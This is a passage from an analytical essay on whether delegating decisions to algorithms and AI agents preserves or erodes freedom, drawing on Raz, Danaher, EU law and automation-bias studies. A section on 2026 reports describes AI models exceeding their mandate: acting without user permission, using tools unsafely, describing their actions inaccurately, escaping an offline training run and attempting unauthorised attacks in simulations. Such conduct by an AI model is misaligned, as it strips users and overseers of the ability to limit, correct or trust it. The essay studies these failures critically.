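The argument from freedom is consistent with these examples. Its defenders can agree that the families in the path of the highways had a claim against the planners, whether or not the benefits of the roads outweighed it. Standard time is easier to defend. It is public, rarely changes, and is the same for everyone, so people can plan by it, and nobody can use it to stop Marta's payment but not her neighbour's.

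### Which differences are of kind?

By one test, a difference is only one of degree if an older organisation could have done the same thing with enough staff and money. Reach, speed and attention to the individual all differ only in degree by this test, although the cost of such attention has fallen enormously. It once took a police state to keep detailed files on millions of people, and a film service can now afford to do so. Secrecy, deriving rules from data and the lack of a way out are not new at all.

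Automated systems seem to differ in kind from bureaucracies because they can decide people's cases without anyone who could refuse or make an exception, which an office could not do however many staff it added. Another difference is that a learned model can apply one rule to everyone even when nobody can state that rule. A tax office could state the rule it applied to everyone. An interview panel might be unable to explain its hunches, but the next panel would have different ones. A market price comes closest, since all buyers may face the same price and nobody can trace everything that caused it, but a buyer who knows the price knows exactly what she needs to get the goods.

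Rule-based software began to replace officials well before learned models were common in such decisions. The claim that earlier technologies overrode people less is therefore fairly safe for paper offices, which needed a person for every case, but doubtful for older software. An objection only to learned models would not cover Robodebt, which used a simple rule.

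## Is handing decisions to a machine a loss of freedom or a use of it?

Nobody asked Dan whether software should work out what he owed, and Marta never told her bank to cancel payments for her. But people also choose to use automated systems. A driver turns on a navigation app, and someone with too many emails lets an AI assistant answer them. Defenders of automation think critics misjudge these cases, because handing a decision to a machine can be a way for people to run their own lives.

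### The case for delegating

Delegation means handing a decision or task to another person or a machine while keeping the power to limit what the delegate may do and to end the arrangement. People did this long before computers. A woman who hires an accountant gives up hundreds of small decisions about her taxes, but she is no less free than a neighbour who does his own. If she had to make every decision in her life unaided, she would have little attention left for the ones she cares about.

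People can also use a machine to stick to their own decisions. The legal scholar Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, describes an app that blocked his other apps so that he could finish writing. The block interfered with him, but it helped him do what he most wanted. Danaher adapts a test from the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which a person is autonomous if she can choose suitable means to her ends, has an adequate range of options, and is free from most interference. Danaher counts a person's own weakness of will as one source of interference.

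For people who depend on others, the gain may be larger. The philosopher Tom O'Shea uses the term *micro-domination* for the situation of disabled people who need a carer's goodwill to get up, eat or go outside. Other people can impose decisions on them that are each too minor to contest in court but together have a major effect on their lives. A care-home resident who could open the door, order lunch and call a taxi through a voice assistant would have to ask permission far less often.

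Danaher also warns against comparing automated systems with an imaginary world in which nobody influences anyone. The Catholic Church once shaped the daily choices of many Europeans throughout their lives. A person probably has more freedom with a search engine, even one that ranks results to suit its owner, than with a priest who decides what she can read.

### Whose reasons does the machine serve?

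Raz also offered an argument that defenders of automation can borrow, though he was writing about governments and experts. On his *service conception of authority*, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do. The normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will do this better by following its directives than by working out the answer themselves. For example, someone who wants to store a dangerous chemical safely should follow a chemist's instructions.

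Raz held that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. Simple arithmetic supports this, although it sounds servile. Suppose Samira, the courier, disagrees with her navigation app about the faster of two routes on 100 trips, and the app is right on 80 of them. She takes the slower route 20 times if she always follows the app and 80 times if she always follows her own judgement. She can do better than always following the app only by recognising some of the trips on which it is wrong. Sometimes she can, for example when she sees that a bridge is closed, and Raz's account allows for disregarding a directive that is clearly mistaken.

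He limited the argument to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. The app can therefore have authority over Samira's route, but a dating app would have no authority over whom she marries, even if it chose better husbands than she could.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* describes an imaginary system that tests this limit. The system detects that a man eats sensibly all day but badly at ten at night. It removes nothing from the menu, but at that hour it rearranges his options so that he is more likely to choose what he would if he were thinking clearly. The essay then extends the system to insurance, medical treatment and careers. If the system's calculations were right, its handling of late-night snacks would pass Raz's main test. Careers are harder, because people partly find out what they value by choosing, and no system can serve values that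 a person has not yet formed.

Raz's conception does not depend on consent, so Marta's bank could also appeal to it. The bank might say that its software served her own reasons when it stopped her from taking a flat she would have regretted. Delegation, by contrast, starts with a person's decision to hand something over. Whether a person asked a machine to decide is a separate question from whether it decides well.

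### Danaher's five mechanisms

In *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, Danaher (2020) argues that people have to assess "algocracy", his word for government by algorithm, case by case. He identifies five mechanisms through which it can promote or undermine freedom.

Handing decisions to a machine can promote autonomy in two ways. *Choice filtration* reduces a person's options to a number she can consider. A Netflix customer facing ten million films in random order might never choose one, although psychologists disagree about how much an excess of options paralyses people. *Cognitive slack* is the attention a person saves when software takes over some of her decisions. If a program pays her regular bills, she has more attention for deciding whether to change jobs.

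The other three in Stephen Downes's summary of Danaher are threats. Algorithms can weaken people's *rationality*. A runner who goes out only when her phone buzzes may stop asking herself whether she wants to run. In his 2019 chapter, Danaher had been inclined to discount this danger because using a digital assistant requires having goals and being able to plan. Algorithms can also *manipulate* people, for instance by hypernudging them with offers timed to their weak moments. They can also subject people to *algorithmic micro-domination*, which extends O'Shea's idea from carers to software. Someone might let separate apps decide when she wakes, what news she reads and which road she takes, and find that she can avoid trouble only by staying within the limits they set.

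The same product can work through several of these mechanisms. A film service that filters well saves customers time searching, but the company chooses the filter and may favor the films that cost it least. Danaher's remark that such tools are "not just ours; they are theirs too" applies even to helpful ones.

### When does delegation preserve autonomy?

John Stuart Mill thought that the principle of liberty could not support a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because the seller would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A person who permanently hands over a single decision loses much less, but she still gives up her power over that decision. Delegation preserves her autonomy when she understands what she has authorized the delegate to do, can limit or withdraw that authority, and can still make the decision herself.

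Danaher's blocking app can pass this test even though its purpose is to stop him from changing his mind. He decides when to turn it on, and if the block ends at a time he has set, he has limited the mandate in advance. He would not have limited it if the company could extend the block whenever it liked.

A navigation app does well on most of these conditions. The driver types in a destination, can tell the app to avoid motorways, and can ignore any turn it suggests. Danaher points out that Google Maps highlights one route so strongly that it can in effect leave her with a single choice, but she can still see the road for herself. The app does less well on her understanding of the mandate. If the company sent her along a slower road to spread out the traffic, it would be choosing her route for other people's reasons, and she probably wouldn't notice.

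She may also lose the ability to find her own way. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that drivers who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate unaided. Thirteen of the 50 drivers came back three years later, and the heavier users among them had declined more, though the sample was very small.

Sources disagree about how much it matters if people lose skills by relying on machines. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* treats autonomy as a capacity that people build through practice and can lose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is less concerned about lost skills. It argues that someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, and that a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, to sense what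 is important to them, or to act on it. This seems right for a city driver, who can buy a map or ask a passer-by, but a mountain guide whose battery might die has more reason to keep practising.

An AI agent is a harder case. It is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without asking the user about each step. Suppose Marta gives an agent access to her email, calendar and bank account and asks it to find her a flat near work. She has not said whether it may pay a holding deposit, tell a landlord about her frozen account, or cancel a dentist's appointment that clashes with a viewing. The legal scholar Michal Gal, whose classification Danaher uses, distinguishes tools that carry out a stated preference from tools that predict what the user would prefer. Marta's agent does both, because she stated a preference about the flat and the agent has to predict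 her other preferences.

Marta can limit the agent's mandate by withholding her bank password or by setting a spending cap that the bank enforces. The cap is safer than an instruction, which the agent might misread. Withdrawing the mandate is harder. She can cut off the agent's access in a minute, but she cannot recall an email that a landlord has read, whereas a driver who rejects a route has usually lost only a few minutes. Being able to withdraw the mandate therefore protects her only if the agent checks with her before doing anything she cannot undo. She could also manage without the agent at first, but after it has handled her bills for two years, she may not know which companies she owes.

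### Agents that exceeded their mandate in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in 2026 that its models sometimes went beyond what people had authorised. In July it described a model that had posted publicly against its instructions. On 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for long tasks with little human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in some internal tests the model carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, or relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. The model also sometimes described its actions inaccurately.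 OpenAI did not set a new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

These reports give no rates, so we can't tell from them how often an ordinary user would have had a problem, and OpenAI found the faults before release. But the inaccurate accounts are especially worrying for anyone who relies on being able to withdraw. If Marta's agent pays a deposit without permission, she can at least stop it from paying another, but she has no reason to intervene unless it tells her about the first.

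Jain also said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but one that is good at getting round obstacles may also get round a limit its user set on purpose.

Stopping an agent can take time even for experts. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Marta's agent could send many emails in that time, and she has no monitoring team.

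The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a related tendency in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks.

Human assistants also exceed their instructions, and an employer may not find out until the damage is done. But an employer can gradually learn how far to trust an assistant, whose faults affect only the people he works for. A fault in a popular model would affect everyone who had delegated decisions to it, and an update could change its behaviour after they had learned to trust it.

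### How much control do people want to keep?

Before AI assistants existed, psychologists mostly worried that people relied on algorithms too little. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not. This was true even when they had seen the model outperform a human forecaster.

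The same researchers tested a remedy in a later paper, published in 2018. They asked people to predict students' percentile scores in a maths test and told them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent did. In a further experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts by only 2 percentiles were about as willing to use the model as those who could adjust them by 10.

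Defenders of automation can welcome this finding, because people will accept an accurate system if they keep some say over it. But changing a forecast by 2 percentiles makes little difference when the forecast is typically off by 17.5 percentiles. A company could win its customers' trust with a control that hardly affects the result, so their willingness to use a system does not show that they can really limit it.

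Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40 percent, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had apparently stopped checking everything and kept control by stepping in when something looked wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise a competent delegate if mistakes are visible. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, but people who ask an assistant how to answer a partner's message have no such test.

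### What people hand over to an assistant

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied what people hand over in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that let them find patterns without reading users' messages. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she would not otherwise do so, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her view.

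It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation had severe potential for distorting beliefs if, for instance, the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It had severe potential for distorting actions if the user handed the assistant many decisions in different parts of her life.

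Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but no distorted value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may not tell the assistant.

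The risk was greatest in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent of which had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations, the figure was below 1 percent. Some users repeatedly asked the assistant what to say to a romantic partner. It supplied the exact words, emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying, and the users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged. Some people later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

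Few of these people had lost the ability to write their own messages. By the four conditions, they could have limited the assistant or stopped using it at any time. They seem to have misjudged the mandate, because they asked for help expressing themselves and received messages that expressed someone else. For Sharma and colleagues, whether deference is harmful depends on whether it leads a person away from the facts or from her own values. Patients, for example, reasonably defer to doctors.

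Among the conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. The researchers suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but they allow that people may have a robust wish to defer. If so, a defender of delegation can say that the assistant gave people what they wanted. That is not enough under Raz's conception, because an answer can please someone today without helping her act on the reasons she has.

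The rates call for some caution. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Severe cases are so rare that a few such mistakes could change their rate considerably. Moderate and severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

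### Can many free choices add up to unfreedom?

A person can come to delegate many everyday decisions. In his blog post *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (2018), Danaher describes a day on which a sleep monitor woke him, a social network prompted him to post, a fitness app prompted him to run, and a mapping app selected his route. He considers the objection that he could turn all of this off, and answers it with the experience of the sociologist Janet Vertesi, who tried to hide her pregnancy from online advertisers. She avoided using credit cards for baby things, asked her family not to mention the pregnancy online, and unfriended an uncle who mentioned it in a private message. When her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair, a sign in the shop warned that staff had to report excessive purchases to the authorities.

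Danaher concludes that Vertesi's attempt to opt out led someone to flag her behaviour as potentially criminal. The passage he quotes shows only that avoiding tracking is extremely laborious and can look suspicious. The sign stated a general rule about gift cards, and Vertesi does not say that anyone reported her. A reader of the post also objected that, on Danaher's account, social norms would count as micro-domination, as would a parent telling a teenager to comb his hair. Danaher's definition partly answers this, because it requires each small instance to be a genuine case of subjection to another's arbitrary will. A reminder to go running does not meet that standard if the user can delete the app and lose nothing.

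When some people hand decisions to a machine, they can affect others who have handed over none. Danaher mentions insurers that offer better terms to drivers who accept monitoring, and warns that such an offer can turn into a threat. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Half are careful and cost it £300 a year each, and half are careless and cost it £900. It cannot tell which are which, so, ignoring profit, it charges everyone £600. It then offers a £300 premium to anyone who accepts monitoring and is found to drive carefully.

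| Careful drivers who accept monitoring | Drivers left unmonitored | Average cost of those left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | £600 |
| 400 | 600 | £800 |
| 490 | 510 | about £888 |

A careful driver who refuses because she values her privacy now pays about £888, although her driving has not changed. Nobody coerced the 490 who accepted, and each had a good reason. But by leaving the shared pool, they raised the price for those who stayed. If the law requires insurance and she needs her car for work, she may have no acceptable way to keep her driving private.

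Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, argued in 1974 that if people start from a just position and every transfer is voluntary, the result is also just. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who becomes rich. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that the fans might have kept their money if they had thought about the power it would give Chamberlain. He added that the result also affects people who agreed to nothing, including children not yet born. The driver who refuses monitoring is in a similar position, because the others' consent covers only what happens to them.

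One person's loss of control therefore differs from a group's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook lacks control over whether he eats. Control comes in degrees, and it depends on how important the goals are and on whether the control is one person's, a coordinated group's or humanity's. Each careful driver who accepted monitoring gained control over her premium, but drivers as a group lost some control over whether anyone could drive unobserved, which none of them had decided to give up.

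Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption alone can stop them from getting what they want. They think AI far below superhuman level could cause this, and that such losses have long been possible.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a much larger and more lasting loss than a woman losing control of her bank account in an otherwise well-ordered society. It argues that even step-by-step progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, without a hostile machine or a sudden takeover. People have influence over economies, cultures and states because these depend on human work. As AI systems replace people in more roles, people would lose the means of keeping these institutions in line with their values. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, the woman might be perfectly satisfied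 with her assistant while people in general could no longer change how their economy worked.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how ordinary delegation might lead towards that future. Before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If using an assistant makes people's work faster but less faithful to their values, the faster work may still win. An editor who writes her own articles would then lose readers to rivals who publish ten machine-drafted articles a day, even if the rivals don't fully endorse them.

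This is a conjecture about institutions, and the conversation data do not test it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who saw their influence shrinking might vote to slow the process while they still could. The conjecture is more plausible where nobody notices the loss of influence, or where each firm and country expects to fall behind if it alone stops.

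The four conditions for delegation are still worth meeting, but one person cannot always meet them alone. Whether Marta can do without an agent depends partly on how many other people looking for flats use one. If landlords accept the first suitable applicant and most applications arrive within a minute of the advertisement, she can withdraw the agent's mandate at any time, but she will then keep losing flats to faster applicants. The driver who refused monitoring cannot get the old premium back alone either. A regulator could narrow the price gap between monitored and unmonitored drivers, but careful drivers who accept monitoring would then get a smaller discount.

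## Can human review, a right to contest or a way out restore control?

Marta can limit what her own AI agent spends, but she has no such control over her bank's fraud detector. People subject to a system they never chose have to rely on other protections. A bank employee might check what the software does, the law might let Marta demand reasons and challenge the result, or she might move her money elsewhere. Each can restore some control, but often too late and not always to the person who lost it.

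### The right to a human decision

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU extended the idea to other decisions in 1995, and since 2018 it has appeared in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Dutch authority fined Uber under the GDPR.

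The article *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it changes their legal position or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

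If Marta had lived in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not have stopped the software from cancelling her deposit at two in the morning. The article allows automated decisions that are authorised by law, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example. She could have asked for a human to review the decision afterwards, but organisations generally have a month to respond to a request under the GDPR, and her account was working again after twelve days.

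A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result. European data protection authorities rejected this in 2017, writing that a person's involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". The National Law Review advises businesses to check that their reviewers have the information, authority and ability to depart from a recommendation.

A company can also claim that somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to erase some entries she said were false. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights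 secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday says employers do.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it decided nothing when it calculated scores. This would have left OQ with nobody to ask about the score, because lenders generally don't have the information SCHUFA held. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's position and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, whether or not anyone complains.

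The ruling helps against systemic exclusion because a rule that covered only individual lenders would miss the company whose score they all use. But its protection depends on how heavily lenders rely on the score, which is hard for an applicant to prove.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a duty that applies even if nobody objects. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For listed uses such as hiring, education and credit, this duty was due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027.

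Article 14 gives control to the operator's staff. A bank employee may be able to reverse a refusal, but the article does not give the applicant a right to speak to that employee.

### Do reviewers correct the software?

Suppose a benefits office asks one employee to check 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day. Even without a break, she has less than 29 seconds for each. She can read a name, a score and a suggested result in that time, but she can't ring an employer about a payslip. To give each case ten minutes, the office would need 21 reviewers.

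Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid missed 3 percent of certain important events. Students with a computer that was supposed to alert them missed 41 percent of the same events when it failed to do so.

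Expertise reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, and about 46 percent when it suggested a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

Training may not be enough either. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge its answers critically. Doctors given sound advice by a language model scored 85 percent on six diagnostic cases, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 percent. This is discouraging for lawmakers who hope that reviewers will resist automation bias once they know about it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act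 focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context would include a quota of 1,000 cases a day.

Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In another 2025 study, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to select candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white and non-white applicants. People who received no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose the two groups about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to 90 percent of the time.

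Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported in 2026 on experiments in which people could consult an AI assistant about short reasoning puzzles. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, wrong answers from the assistant lowered people's scores even though the researchers paid them for correct answers and told them how they were doing.

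These studies included many planted errors, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers of a real system make mistakes. People also defer to human experts. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with more than 1,300 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's.

Reviewers also sometimes reverse correct results. Suppose the benefits office's software gets 50 of the 1,000 cases wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but overturns 30 good recommendations, so the office ends up with 60 mistakes. A manager who cared only about accuracy would stop the reviews. There would still be a reason to keep them if the reviewer could talk to claimants instead of seeing only the screen, because she could then learn facts that the form had no place for, such as an amputation.

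In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the promise of oversight helps agencies justify systems they should not be using. Before adopting an algorithm, he argues, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval.

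Human review may also harm the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for someone blamed for a system she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas blaming an operator protects the technology and the company behind it. The employee with 29 seconds per case is in this position because her name is on every file.

### Reasons and a right to object

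A person who can contest a decision can point out a mistake herself instead of hoping that a reviewer will notice it, but she needs to know what to contest.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her automatically. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic it used, and another court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

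The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as in the letter that gave Marta a target for her debts. If the agency gave the customer a different result from the one it actually produced, it must explain the actual one, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade*.

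Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they have to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. This is a gain for applicants, since SCHUFA had refused to give OQ the details. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. Anyone seriously harmed by the decision can ask the organisation what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This would help a job applicant who might not be able to use Article 22 because her recruiter had followed a recommendation. But it entitles her only to an explanation. It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending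 the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most duties in the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses as those duties.

Britain loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender can usually automate its refusals and deal with the people who object, whereas an EU lender needs an exception first. As with Robodebt, many people with good grounds to object never do, or don't find out in time.

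The EU has given stronger rights to people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive entitles them to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a chance to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks.

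The directive also makes it easier for workers to establish that they are employees. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, including through software, the platform has to prove that the worker is not an employee. A courier recognised as an employee could then challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal, as some of the couriers Donoghue interviewed could.

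Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the EU's 27 countries (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline, according to 444's Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which draws on a count by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

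In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft law. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so a German courier can't yet hold a platform to these rules, though she can still rely on Article 22. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court. In 2025 the CJEU fined Germany 34 million euros for delaying a law on whistle-blowers, but such fines do not go to the workers affected by the delay.

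### What can an appeal repair?

What Marta can recover depends on how soon someone with authority steps in:

| When someone steps in | What Marta can still have |
|---|---|
| Before the software cancels the payment | The flat, and a working account |
| By noon on Friday | The flat, if the bank sends the deposit again at once |
| Two weeks later | A working account, but not the flat |
| After a complaint and a court case | Perhaps some money, and a ruling that helps other customers |

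OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to court. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, but the German court still had to decide her case. A ruling more than five years after her complaint could not give her the chance to use the loan as she had wanted to in 2018.

An appeal after the loss can therefore compensate for a sudden override, but often can't undo it. Governments can avoid some of these losses by hearing the person first. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state had to offer people on welfare a hearing before ending their payments, because anyone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. In 1976 the Court declined to require a hearing before ending disability benefits. It told judges to weigh what the person could lose, and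 the risk of a mistake, against the cost to the government.

German law often suspends an official decision while the person challenges it, though there are many exceptions, including taxes. Such a rule would have let Deanna Amato keep her tax refund until officials had obtained her pay records.

This would not work for every suspicious payment, since thieves would appeal and take the money in the meantime. But if the bank had held Marta's payment until she confirmed it, even at six in the morning, the deposit would still have reached the landlord by noon.

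Late appeals can also help people who never appeal. A company that expects an outsider to reverse its bad decisions has a reason to make fewer of them, and on Pettit's theory such a check reduces the company's domination of everyone it has power over. But this works only if enough people appeal or if rulings apply beyond a single case, which Terry Carney's rulings on Robodebt did not.

### When can people leave?

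Someone who cancels a film subscription regains control immediately, without having to persuade anyone. The economist Albert Hirschman, in a 1970 book, called this *exit* and contrasted it with *voice*, or complaining in the hope of changing things. Exit requires that the person has an acceptable alternative and knows that the system is a reason to leave.

OQ could not leave SCHUFA because she had never been its customer. Avoiding credit might not have helped her, since lenders may treat someone with no record as a risk. People can leave a benefits agency only by giving up the benefit. Giving it up would not have protected Dan from Robodebt, because the software examined payments he had already received.

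Samira could leave her delivery app, but she would lose the 4.9 rating that took her three years to earn. The Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to take their ratings with them, but other companies don't have to give those ratings any weight. EU law also gives anyone legally resident in the EU a right to a basic payment account, with exceptions such as money laundering. This might help Marta if several banks used the same fraud detector and all turned her away.

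Other laws let people stay with a company but avoid its software. Under EU rules due to apply from June 2026, people who meet a chatbot when buying financial services online can ask for a human. Under rules due to apply from November 2026, loan applicants whom a lender has assessed automatically can ask a person to explain the assessment and review the decision. California will go further in January 2027 by generally letting people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. But a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with authority to change the result, which the man on Marta's helpline lacked.

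Even an easy exit can weaken the position of those who stay. Hirschman noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. If a bank offered a personal adviser to anyone who paid £20 a month, the customers most able to press for a better fraud detector would have less reason to do so.

### Decisions that only people may make

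A stricter remedy would forbid governments from automating certain decisions. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call these decisions the *non-delegable core*. It includes any decision that determines someone's fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or calls for moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. Their examples include decisions about bail, welfare and child protection. Under their proposal, a person must take part in making each of these decisions, not just supervise from a distance or look at the result afterwards.

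Engin and colleagues argue that someone has to answer for a decision of this kind, and that software cannot bear responsibility. They leave open whether software could decide as well as people, whereas Weizenbaum thought computers lacked compassion and wisdom.

They consider three objections. The first is that the software's decisions are already human ones because people wrote its rules. They reply that this fails in cases the people who wrote them did not anticipate, which are typical of the core. The second is that another AI system could check the original one, but they think this only adds a step without making a person responsible for the result. The third, which they find hardest, is that good software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They grant this, but reply that it improves what the system does without settling who is responsible for it.

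Their reply may not satisfy the people whose cases are being decided. In a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another in the same building. Both judges were identifiable people, but an applicant who drew the stricter one might reasonably have preferred software, if it treated similar cases alike and she could appeal to a person.

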